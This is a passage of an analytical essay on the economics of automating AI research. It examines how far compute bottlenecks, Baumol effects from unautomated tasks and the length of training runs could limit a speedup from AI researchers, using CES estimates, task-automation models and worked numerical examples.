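The range also depends on the weights. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put compute's elasticity at about 0.67, based on their guess that compute makes up 59 to 75 per cent of AI companies' research spending. With a weight of two thirds on compute, a ρ of −0.2 gives a ceiling of about 8 instead of 32. Cutting labour fiftyfold then slows research by a factor of 5.3, and increasing it fiftyfold speeds research up by a factor of 2.7. To keep the ceiling at 30, ρ would have to be about −0.12.

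Davidson lists the replies roughly from least to most important, and the last is that some routes to better AI need few large experiments. Researchers might extrapolate from small runs, improve the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks, or have models generate training data for better ones. If a laboratory needs only one route to work, the weak-links principle does not apply, and the objection succeeds only if a shortage of compute blocks every route.

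How far labour can stand in for compute depends on how much progress can come from work that needs no experiments. Suppose that such work supplies a fifth of today's progress and grows in proportion to labour, while the rest follows the CES formula with ρ = −0.4. Fifty times the labour would then speed up research by a factor of 13, instead of the 3.5 expected if all progress followed the formula. A fiftieth of the labour would slow research by a factor of 17, so the two effects would be close to symmetric even though compute limited most of the work. If only 2 per cent of progress came from work without experiments, the speedup would be about 4.4. Proportional growth is also a generous assumption, because the easiest improvements tend to come first.

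Davidson takes the objection seriously. Forethought's note gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software progress will at some point raise effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) at least 100,000-fold within a year, without more hardware.

### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the manufacturing figure with one from AI companies. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek over various years between 2014 and 2024. There are 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu assume that a company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and research compute for the research it wants to do. When compute becomes cheaper relative to labour, the company buys more compute per worker, and the size of that response reveals σ, the elasticity of substitution:

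ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much research compute per worker (K/H) changes when the average wage changes relative to the price of a unit of compute (w/r). If σ is 2, a one per cent rise in wages relative to compute prices raises compute per worker by about two per cent. Each company has its own constant in the equation, so lasting differences between companies do not affect the estimate of σ.

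This regression gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 once Whitfill and Wu allow for uncertainty in the data. The estimate is high because compute per worker rose by a larger proportion than the price of compute fell relative to wages. If this estimate is right, labour and compute are strong substitutes. With equal weights on the two, a fiftyfold increase in labour would speed up research by a factor of 19, while a fiftyfold cut would slow it by a factor of only 2.7. This is the opposite of the asymmetry Epoch AI feared.

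The second model assumes that useful experiments grow in size along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu replace research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which they calculate by dividing its research compute by its training compute. This adds the logarithm of training compute to the regression, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for uncertainty in the data. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labour and experiments are perfect complements, and extra labour alone would achieve nothing.

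Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with parts of the data removed and with different methods.

| Version | Observations | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
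| Variation in local wages only | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is true of the last column but not quite of the one before it. There, a different calculation of compute prices lowers σ to 0.89, on the complements side of 1, which corresponds to a ρ of −0.12 and falls inside Davidson's range. The last column, which covers 2020 onwards, gives an estimate of 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so it is also compatible with mild complements. The evidence for strong substitution therefore depends on the years before 2020 and on one method of calculating compute prices.

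### Why the size of frontier runs reverses the answer

The same history can support both answers. Suppose that over several years wages double, the price of compute falls to a tenth, research compute per worker rises 400-fold, and the largest training runs grow 1,000-fold. Labour has become 20 times as expensive relative to compute, and companies have responded by using 400 times as much compute per worker. Since 400 is 20 squared, σ is 2.

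A near-frontier experiment, however, now takes 1,000 times as much compute at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs 100 times as much as before, or 50 times as much relative to wages. Companies run only 60 per cent fewer of these experiments per worker despite that fiftyfold rise in relative price, which implies a σ of about 0.23. On either account, spending on compute has risen 20-fold relative to spending on wages. This suggests substitution if the relevant price is that of a unit of compute, which fell, but complementarity if it is that of a near-frontier experiment, which rose.

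The data cannot show which account is right. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute for most companies and years, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. They based this on a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. The exact fraction does not affect σ, because it is absorbed into the constant, but a change in the fraction over time would. A fixed fraction also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, which Whitfill and Wu warn could make the second estimate badly wrong.

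Assuming that research compute is always a third of training compute also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which is largely why the second regression explains 98 per cent of the variation. The regression then tests only whether, for a given size of training run, a company employed fewer people when labour became relatively more expensive. A σ near zero means that Whitfill and Wu found no sign of this. But OpenAI and Anthropic were doubling or tripling their headcount each year towards the end of the period, and rapidly growing companies may hire for many reasons besides the relative price of chips.

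Later figures cast doubt on the fixed one-third ratio of experimental to final training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. That is about nine units of experimental compute for each unit of final training compute, compared with a third of a unit in Whitfill and Wu's data. The two sources may define research and training differently, and neither provides a series going back to 2014.

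The other inputs have problems too. The headcounts include operations and product staff. Wages for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018 came from company accounts, but most others came from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. When a company released no major model in a year, Whitfill and Wu reused the previous year's training compute. They also treat all workers as alike, so even with perfect data they could have estimated the effect of adding researchers but learned little about the effect of making researchers faster.

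Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the models. The first has better data, but if it were correctly specified, adding training compute should not have changed the estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they co-wrote with Cunningham and colleagues in September 2026, calls the findings inconclusive and lists no newer estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, mentions that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labour and leaves the matter to future research. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* says ρ is generally agreed to be negative, but that agreement is based more on argument than on measurement.

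### Seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet

The history of the field offers a rougher test. Greenblatt and Lifland point out that AI researchers in 2025 had over ten million times as much compute as at the time of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep-learning boom. A commenter on Forethought's note estimates that the labour devoted to leading AI research grew only 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If labour and compute were strong complements, this uneven growth should have made one of them nearly worthless.

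Suppose that compute grew 10,000 times as much as labour between 2012 and 2025, and that ρ is −0.4. If the two inputs were equally important in 2025, labour's elasticity in 2012 would have been about 0.02, and doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by less than 2 per cent. If they were equally important in 2012, compute's elasticity would have fallen to about 0.02 by 2025, even though companies were spending billions of dollars on it. At ρ = −0.2, the smaller elasticity would be about 0.14 in either case, which is easier to believe.

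A reply under Forethought's note objects that compute also became vastly cheaper, so companies would have bought more of it per worker unless labour and compute were perfect complements. On this view, the quantities mean little without the prices. That is a fair point about quantities, but it does not explain the spending. If labour and compute were complements, cheaper chips should have reduced compute's share of the budget, and the original commenter observed that this seems not to have happened.

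Davidson found the AlexNet argument "pretty compelling" against the simple CES model, and took it as a further reason to put ρ above −0.2. The argument is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments. If each of these uses 1 per cent of the compute of the largest training run, a laboratory whose total compute and largest run both grow ten-million-fold can run only as many as before. Davidson guessed that the number had fallen a little over the decade, while labour had grown about 100-fold, or tenfold after allowing for lower average quality and duplicated work. From an equal starting point, a tenfold rise in labour relative to experiments would reduce labour's elasticity from 0.5 to about 0.28 if ρ were −0.4, so labour would still be useful. Companies would have to keep spending more on compute to maintain the same number of experiments, which fits what they have done.

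Davidson had earlier used the same history for the opposite purpose, arguing in Forethought's note that if near-frontier experiments were a true bottleneck, their growing scarcity should have slowed algorithmic progress over the past ten years. The two uses are compatible if the number of these experiments fell only slightly and extra labour made up for it, but nobody has tracked that number. One commenter on the note suggested that it need not have fallen at all, since a company that raises its spending per model from $1 million to $100 million can still use half its compute on 500 experiments at a thousandth of full scale. Davidson replied, without much confidence, that OpenAI's largest runs in 2015 took far less than a tenth of its compute and that this was no longer true. Under the 2024 estimate, OpenAI could have run about 900 experiments, each 1 per cent of the size of that year's final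 training runs combined, but a figure for one year does not show a trend.

### Whether small experiments are enough

If small experiments reliably predicted the results of large runs, a shortage of near-frontier experiments would matter little. In the discussion under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt found it somewhat implausible that lessons from experiments much smaller than the frontier, but still large in absolute terms, would fail to carry over or quickly stop being useful. Davidson questioned whether researchers could have developed reasoning models, tool use, or training from human feedback by running many experiments on models the size of GPT-2, since those models may have been too weak for such methods to show any benefit.

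Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that researchers have published many ideas that worked at small scale but gave no gain or did harm at larger scales. Leading developers therefore test new methods close to the scale where they intend to use them. The commenter, who had no inside knowledge of a leading company, guessed that these tests are within a factor of 100 of the final run's scale. Greenblatt accepted that methods often fail to transfer, but noted that a strong version of this view would imply that all past algorithmic progress is irrelevant to much larger future systems. Yet developers still use the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models.

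Later evidence gives the sceptics some support. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, have improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale. Over five years, that compounds to about 8-fold at small scale and almost 100-fold at the frontier. A laboratory that could run only small experiments might have missed much of the benefit, or failed to notice which ideas were valuable. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to exploit them, so capabilities eventually stagnate if compute stops growing. But they also offer a more hopeful explanation for the slower progress at small scale. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they had little reason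 to look for algorithms that work best at small scale, and they would have more reason to do so if compute stopped growing.

A company could also run more near-frontier experiments by aiming for a smaller frontier model. Greenblatt suggested that AutomatedCorp could optimise for a training run of about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, giving up perhaps three orders of magnitude of training compute. This would set it back by the equivalent of a little over four years of algorithmic progress, but each tenfold reduction in the size of the target run would allow ten times as many experiments near that size. Davidson agreed that this was a plausible strategy, and that a company should take it if a target run ten times smaller let it progress 100 times faster. A company therefore has some choice over how many near-frontier experiments it can run, and a much larger workforce would change the best choice.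 The strategy fails if the capabilities the company wants appear only in larger models.

### The man with the abacus

A commenter on Forethought's note put a more extreme version of the AlexNet argument to Davidson, with two examples in which a CES formula with ρ = −0.4 and equal weights leads to absurd conclusions. In the first, AI companies have their present staff, but their only computer is a man with an abacus. The commenter says modern chips, however many trillions of times faster than the abacus, would then speed up AI progress only about fourfold (the formula gives closer to six). In the second, the world has today's compute but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as able as the median employee but thinks ten times more slowly. By the same reasoning, billions of superintelligent colleagues could make the field only about four times faster than Bob alone, but existing companies are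 already far faster than that.

Davidson replied that neither world could justify equal weights, because the weights describe how much each input contributes at the margin in a particular situation. In the abacus world, one more AI researcher would be worth almost nothing, because there would be no computer to use. In Bob's world, nobody would pay for more chips, because Bob could not keep the existing ones busy. People there would see at once which input was limiting them. At real companies, high salaries for the best researchers and constant requests for more compute suggest that both inputs are valuable, so Davidson thinks equal weights are roughly right.

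Letting the weights change avoids the absurd result. A CES production function with a negative ρ can then describe a world where labour is scarce, a world where compute is scarce, and the present. This does not explain why the present should be the balanced case.

Davidson called a less extreme example probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version. In it, a company has OpenAI's resources, but its staff are aliens who think ten times more slowly than humans, and its best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. If near-frontier experiments and labour are strong complements, the aliens would have more compute than they could use, and extra chips would be useless to them. Yet they could surely use the chips to search automatically through many network designs, or to run every experiment at full scale and avoid having to extrapolate. Biological evolution produced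 intelligence through enormous amounts of trial and error, with no researchers. A defender of the near-frontier version could still argue that more compute would not help the aliens.

The commenter who proposed the abacus also described a model in which compute could still limit progress despite these examples. In it, more compute always helps, and labour multiplies the result by up to some maximum factor. Slow researchers could then greatly reduce output while fast ones added little, whether or not labour and compute were in balance. The commenter found this somewhat plausible, but thought it odd that extra labour would eventually become useless even if labour and compute grew together. Davidson found this less strange, since there may be a limit to how well anyone can design an experiment, though it probably wouldn't matter before a tenfold speedup.

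### Experiments that would measure substitution

The most direct way to learn how well labour replaces compute is to vary the amounts of each deliberately. Ho and Whitfill propose giving groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much software innovation each group achieves. They also suggest developing algorithms on small training runs and testing how well they work on large ones. If most of the algorithms still worked at the larger scale, compute would be less of a bottleneck than it seems. The final tests would require frontier-scale runs, which few organisations can afford.

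Cunningham and colleagues propose randomising both labour and experimental compute across teams within a company. Because this is expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour. A still cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The managers' answers would give a reasonable idea of today's elasticities but almost no information about ρ, because a doubling is too small a change to reveal it. Questions about tenfold or fiftyfold changes would be more informative, though managers have no experience of changes that large.

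Few companies could give a team 50 times as many human researchers, but many could give it 50 times as much AI labour. If AI agents already did most of a team's work, a company could give some teams 50 times the usual amount of labour and others a fiftieth, while keeping compute the same for all. This would test symmetry directly, without estimating ρ. The main difficulty would be that teams in the same company share results and depend on the same large training runs. A team with very little labour could still benefit from other teams' discoveries, and a team with a great deal might not be able to try its best ideas at full scale.

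## Baumol effects when only some research tasks speed up

Scarce compute is one reason why much faster researchers might not bring much faster research. Another is that research consists of many tasks, such as choosing questions, writing code and interpreting results, and AI may speed up only some of them. The slow tasks would then take up a growing share of the time. This is the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol.

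### The horn quintet

Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) divides economic activities into two kinds according to the role of labour. In manufacturing, labour is only a means to a product, so firms can keep finding ways to use less of it. In teaching or live music, the labour is more or less the product itself. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and critics and audiences would not welcome an attempt to reduce it.

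Baumol's model has a slow sector, where output per hour never changes, and a fast one, where it grows at a constant rate r:

slow output = aL₁

fast output = bL₂e^(rt)

L₁ and L₂ are the numbers of workers in the two sectors, a and b are constants, and t is time. Because workers can change jobs, wages in both sectors rise at the same rate as productivity in the fast sector. In the fast sector, higher productivity offsets the higher wages, so the cost of each unit stays the same. The slow sector has no productivity growth to offset the higher wages, so its unit cost rises without limit.

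What happens next depends on the buyers. They may give up the slow product, as Baumol thought they had largely given up stately houses. If they instead keep buying the two products in the same proportion, workers have to move to the slow sector, and total output grows at:

growth rate = r / (1 + qe^(rt))

Here q is the number of slow-sector workers for each fast-sector worker at the start. Suppose the sectors begin with equal numbers of workers and r is 2 per cent a year. The economy initially grows by 1 per cent a year. After a century, 88 per cent of workers are in the slow sector and the economy grows by only 0.24 per cent a year, although productivity in the fast sector is still rising by 2 per cent.

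Research requires its tasks in roughly fixed proportions. A laboratory that writes code 50 times faster can't produce 50 times as many findings unless someone also interprets the extra results. It can reduce the slow work somewhat, for example by choosing experiments that are easy to interpret, and this weakens the Baumol effect.

### Ten tasks, eight of them faster

Suppose a research project consists of ten one-day tasks done in sequence. The time needed for eight of them depends on how fast the researchers work, and the other two always take a day.

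If the researchers become 50 times slower, the eight tasks take 400 days and the project takes 402, which is 40.2 times as long as before. If they become 50 times faster, the eight tasks take 0.16 days and the project takes 2.16, so output is only 4.6 times as high as before. The eight tasks now take up 7 per cent of the project's time, down from 80 per cent, so doubling their speed again would add less than 4 per cent to output. By Amdahl's law, even infinitely fast researchers could not raise output more than fivefold.

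The next table varies the number of tasks that change speed.

| Tasks that change speed 50-fold | Slowdown factor | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 25.5 | 2.0 |
| 8 of 10 | 40.2 | 4.6 |
| 9 of 10 | 45.1 | 8.5 |
| 10 of 10 | 50 | 50 |

If the last two tasks also change speed, the slowdown increases only from 40-fold to 50-fold, but the speedup increases from 4.6-fold to 50-fold. We therefore cannot tell how large a speedup to expect by imagining a company of very slow researchers.

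The asymmetry depends on the tasks being complements. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models research with a Cobb-Douglas formula, which multiplies the outputs of all the tasks together. Under that formula, if eight of ten tasks change speed 50-fold, output changes by a factor of 23, whether the tasks speed up or slow down.

### Moving researchers to the slow tasks

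The example also assumes that nobody changes jobs, whereas in Baumol's model labour moves to where productivity is not improving. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, combine this movement with automation. They assume that output requires many complementary tasks, that machines can do a fraction a of them, and that people do the rest. Machines and people each spread themselves evenly over their own tasks. They first apply the formula to the production of goods. For research, it reads:

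Y = [a^(1−ρ) M^ρ + (1 − a)^(1−ρ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, L is human labour and M is the labour that AI systems supply, measured in human equivalents. The substitution parameter ρ now measures how well one task can replace another, instead of how well labour can replace compute. Output is an average of the effort put into each automated task and the effort put into each human task. When ρ is negative, the smaller of the two counts for more.

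If AI labour becomes unlimited, output approaches a ceiling, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives for AI research:

ceiling = L × (1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ))

With 80 per cent of tasks automated and σ at 0.5 (a ρ of −1), output can rise to at most 25 times what the same staff could produce without machines. In the ten-task example, the limit was 5 times. It is higher here because the people who used to do the eight automated tasks now work on the other two, which get five times as much labour as before.

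Moving researchers between tasks also helps when the fast tasks are not infinitely fast. Suppose that ten researchers start with one task each, and that twice as many people finish a task in half the time. When eight tasks become 50 times faster, the best arrangement puts about 3.2 people on each slow task and less than half a person on each fast one. Output then rises 10.2 times instead of 4.6. Moving people also reduces the slowdown, from a factor of 40.2 to 34.3, so the asymmetry narrows, but the slowdown is still more than three times as large as the speedup. These gains require extra people to be useful on the slow tasks, which they may not be if the slow task is one person's judgement about what to try next.

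Aghion and colleagues conclude that the Baumol effect can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates the production of ideas. In their model of goods production, they also consider a case in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The economy approaches full automation but grows at a steady rate, and machines' share of income settles at around a third. Workers earn the other two thirds because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

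### How much automation a tenfold speedup would need

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much faster a laboratory could advance with a fixed budget. It pays market prices for people and machines, and it uses a machine for a task only where that is cheaper than a person. If machines became infinitely productive at every task they did, the speedup would be:

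maximum speedup = [h(1 − m)]^(−1/(1−σ))

Here m is machines' current share of research spending, and h is the fraction of today's human tasks that people would still do. The term in brackets is the share of today's spending that goes to tasks people would still do.

Jones mostly sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, to 0.5 and m, machines' share of research spending, to a third, based on American and OECD figures for research spending. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do but took over no new ones, research would be only 2.25 times as fast. Some of those machines are telescopes and particle accelerators, which better AI would not replace. If AI did half of the machine tasks, research would be at most 1.44 times as fast.

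Automating human tasks has a much larger effect. With a quarter of them automated, the maximum speedup is 4, and with 90 per cent automated it is 225. For a tenfold speedup, AI has to take over roughly half of the human tasks, however capable it is. With 60 per cent automated, reaching that speedup would require machines about 100 times as productive as today's, and with 80 per cent, about ten times.

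These maximums are probably too high for the first year or two after a sudden advance, because they assume that the laboratory can spend what it saves on more people for the remaining tasks. A company whose coding had become nearly free could not quickly hire several times as many excellent researchers. Jones and Tonetti leave such movement out of their simplest calculation. If tasks that account for a share c of costs become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, then:

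gain = [1/(1 − c)]^(σ/(1−σ))

Applying this to the whole economy, they calculate that infinite productivity in cognitive tasks worth a third of GDP would raise output by 18 per cent if σ is 0.3, and by 50 per cent if σ is 0.5.

The following table applies the two formulas to a laboratory with ten equal tasks, where people previously did all ten and AI becomes infinitely fast at eight.

| σ between tasks | Ceiling if staff stay where they are | Ceiling if staff move to the slow tasks |
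|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.61 | 12 | 62 |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a baseline of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3. They argue that the usual estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, many of them between 0.3 and 0.7, are an upper bound for the elasticity between tasks, because firms also automate more tasks when labour is expensive.

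For research itself, Benjamin Jones relies on earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor that covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It found complements in all of them, with a median σ of about 0.5. Those estimates come from differences between the people on a team, so they mainly measure how far a weaker colleague holds back a stronger one. The idea that a slow task may hold back a laboratory in the same way is an analogy. Jones points out that a mistake at one critical step often ruins a whole project. That is a good reason to expect complements in fields where errors are hard to repair, but it applies less to AI research, where researchers can often discard a failed experiment and run another.

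### When AI does all of the thinking

Two different bottlenecks can limit a project's speedup by the same amount. Suppose a ten-day project consists of six days of work that AI can do, two days of work that only people can do, and two days of waiting for experiments.

- **Partial automation:** AI does its part 50 times faster, while people do theirs at the old speed. The project takes 4.12 days, a speedup of 2.4.
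- **Full automation:** AI does all eight days of work 50 times faster. The project takes 2.16 days, a speedup of 4.6.

At SlowCorp, people would be 50 times slower at all eight days of work, and the project would take 40.2 times as long. Because the slowdown affects all of their work, its proper counterpart is full automation. A forecaster who reasons from SlowCorp to a company where AI writes the code and people choose the experiments is comparing a change in eight days of work with a change in six.

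AutomatedCorp's researchers are all AI systems, so it has no human bottleneck. The upper limits on speedup that Benjamin Jones, and separately Jones and Tonetti, derive from tasks that remain with people therefore do not apply to it. Doubts about whether AI will learn to choose good experiments concern whether or when AutomatedCorp will exist, not how fast it would be. The tenfold or twentyfold speedup that Greenblatt and Lifland infer for AutomatedCorp cannot be used to predict the speedup at a company that still depends on human judgement.

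Full automation does not guarantee a large speedup either. In one of Benjamin Jones's examples, machines do half of research tasks, and his assumptions imply that they are about four times as cost-effective as people. If they took over the other half with the same advantage, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. If they were no more cost-effective than people at those remaining tasks, research would not speed up. AutomatedCorp avoids this problem because its researchers are both fast and cheap to run.

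That leaves the compute for experiments and the calendar time they take. Even if the researchers are automated, it is still disputed how well labour can replace compute. Jones expects extreme intelligence to multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and perhaps only modestly in drug development and particle physics. AI research has features of both, because it produces software but much of its knowledge comes from large experiments.

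### Whether automation reaches the slow tasks

Supporters of a fast speedup can reply that the slow tasks may not stay slow. In the ten-task example, doubling the speed of the eight fast tasks adds less than 4 per cent to output, while bringing a ninth task up to their speed adds more than 80 per cent, so a company would have a strong incentive to speed up a ninth task.

Economic history gives this reply some support. Jones and Tonetti estimated that American private businesses would have lost at least 87 per cent of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving but firms had automated no further tasks after 1950. Machines improved at each task at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, and most of the benefit came from using them for more tasks. The estimate is fragile because they asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated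 and when. If automation spread at half the rate ChatGPT reported, machines improved as little as 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, and the result mostly disappears.

Their forecasts depend heavily on how fast automation spreads. In their model, new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which speeds up the production of both goods and ideas. If machines across the economy improve at the rate typical of private business, annual growth rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If they improve as fast as in the computer industry, income becomes infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. Bazzichi and colleagues contrast such models with one by Davidson and co-authors, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

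For AI research, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast automation spreads. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. The calculation assumes that AI can do every task up to some length and none beyond it. Given the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and the paper attributes 46 per cent of its growth to better software. On those figures, software progress alone would cut the human share of the work by about two-thirds each year. A laboratory with two slow human tasks out of ten would have the equivalent of 0.6 left after a year, and the ceiling on its speedup would rise from 5 to 16,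 even if nobody changed jobs.

It would be a mistake to read much precision into that.

The 60 per cent figure is based on 96 test tasks, and at the low end of the paper's range each doubling automates only 30 per cent of the remaining work. The larger problem is the assumption that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI. Charles Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert. That decision may take an expert five minutes, so if length determined difficulty, AI should have taken it over long ago.

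New human tasks can also appear as old ones disappear. Benjamin Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's example of particle physics, where computers transformed some key tasks but people still do a large share of the important ones. Similarly, if AI systems write far more code, people may have much more to check.

A burst of rapid progress would not show that the bottleneck had gone. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of model development it is good at, and then the remaining parts stall progress. They suggest that AI will help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making models run more efficiently, and less with new model designs.

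The time people spend on the slow tasks per completed project would be better evidence of whether automation has reached them than their share of working time, which rises whenever other tasks speed up. If researchers still needed two days per project for the same two tasks after coding had become almost instantaneous, automation would not have reached those tasks. Anthropic has sorted its model-development work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. It has published only aggregate shares, so outsiders cannot see whether the categories most resistant to automation are changing.

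Spending could provide another sign. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, the ratio of machines' share of income to labour's share is:

machine share ÷ human share = [a/(1 − a)]^(1−ρ) × (M/L)^ρ

When ρ is negative, increasing the supply of AI labour reduces AI's share of total earnings, while automating more tasks increases it. For example, if ρ is −1 and a laboratory has 50 times as much AI labour as human labour, AI would earn 24 per cent of the total with eight of ten tasks automated and 62 per cent with nine automated. If AI's share rose even as AI became cheaper and more plentiful, that would therefore suggest that automation was spreading. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of their research budgets AI companies spend on running models for research.

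A company could also test the two kinds of improvement separately by giving some teams an AI system that works twice as fast but can do nothing new, and others a system that works at the old speed but can handle one more kind of task. If the first group's output barely rose and the second group's rose a lot, the remaining human tasks would be the bottleneck. If neither group's output rose much, the teams would probably be waiting for experiments.

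## Experiment duration and the limits of parallel work

A company that had automated every research task would still have to wait for its experiments. With more chips, it could start experiments sooner and run more of them in parallel, but it could do much less to shorten each one. The same wait would also seem longer to faster researchers. For AutomatedCorp's staff, who work 50 times faster than humans, a 90-day training run would feel like about 12 years.

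### Why extra chips shorten a run only so far

A model learns in steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how to adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and make the adjustment. Each step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so the steps can't run in parallel. With more chips, a developer can put more text into each batch, which gives a better estimate of the right adjustment and reduces the number of steps needed. But even a perfect estimate produces only one adjustment, so beyond a "critical" batch size, larger batches barely reduce the number of steps. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) found this for its own type of model.

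*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a rule for this threshold that other researchers had fitted to experiments:

critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47

D is the total amount of training data, and both quantities are in tokens. For a run on 1 billion tokens, the threshold is about 390,000 tokens, so the run needs about 2,600 steps. For 152 billion tokens, the threshold is about 4.1 million, and the run needs about 37,000 steps. If the rule holds, a hundred times as much data requires more than 11 times as many steps, however many chips the developer owns. Beyond the threshold, only chips that finish each step sooner or methods that need fewer steps would shorten the run.

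The largest training runs take months. Training Meta's Llama 3 took about 90 days, and Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop around 2027 because runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, since a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms and may overtake one who started earlier.

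A simple calculation gives the same limit. Suppose a developer has to finish by a fixed date, and each year of delay in starting multiplies the value of a day's training by e^g. A run of T years is then worth T × e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold each year and that what a dollar of hardware can do improves 1.35-fold. That makes g about 1.4 and T about 8.6 months. If algorithmic progress became ten times faster, T would fall to about 32 days. Faster research would shorten the longest run worth doing, so the developer would have to use more chips at once or accept less training.

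Most experiments are much shorter than the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes how companies first test ideas at various scales. The public figures on experiment length come mostly from small problems such as the NanoGPT speedrun, which METR (2026) describes as a contest to train a language model to a set standard on eight H100s as fast as possible. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents did about 10,000 runs in two weeks on one version of the contest. Each run took an average of 1.4 hours on one H200, a newer Nvidia chip, or about ten minutes if spread over eight.

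A near-frontier experiment takes longer. An experiment using 1 per cent of a 90-day run's compute would take nearly a day on all of that run's chips, or nine days on a tenth of them.

### Preparing one test while the last one runs

Suppose a test takes 6 days to run and researchers need 4 days to prepare each one. They prepare the next test while the current one runs, so they start a new test every 6 days.

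If the researchers were ten times slower, preparation would take 40 days. The chips would be idle most of the time, and the cycle would be 6.7 times as long. If the researchers were ten times faster, preparation would take less than half a day, but the cycle would still take 6 days.

This asymmetry is larger than under Amdahl's law, which applies if the team prepares and runs its tests in sequence. Each cycle would then last 10 days at normal speed, 46 with slower researchers and 6.4 with faster ones, so the slowdown factor would be 4.6 and the speedup factor 1.6. The overlapping cycle is the extreme case of complements, where a company needs its inputs in fixed proportions. In that cycle, the researchers could spend 50% longer on preparation without delaying anything, so a manager who observed only small changes in their speed would conclude that neither slowdowns nor speedups affect output.

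Faster preparation still helps when each test depends on the previous result, although this gain is not reflected in the number of tests a team can run in the overlapping cycle, where it prepares each test before it knows the last result. If a discovery takes ten dependent tests, the team can't overlap them and needs 100 days. A team that prepares ten times faster needs 64 days. Amdahl's law therefore applies to this kind of work, and the more extreme asymmetry applies when tests don't build on each other's results.

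### The longest chain of dependent tasks

The duration of a whole project depends on its longest chain of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before. Project managers call this the critical path. If each chain contains h days of researchers' work and w days of waiting, and the researchers become k times as fast, then:

duration = the largest value of (h/k + w) among the chains

The table shows a project with two chains, both of which have to finish before the project does.

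| | Normal speed | 10 times slower | 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A: 50 days of work, 10 of waiting | 60 days | 510 days | 15 days |
| Chain B: 10 days of work, 40 of waiting | 50 days | 140 days | 41 days |
| Whole project | 60 days | 510 days | 41 days |

The slowdown factor is 8.5 and the speedup factor is about 1.5, though the speedup would be 4 without chain B. Chain B has no effect on the project at normal speed or when the researchers are slower, so a forecaster who imagines a company of slow researchers has no reason to consider it.

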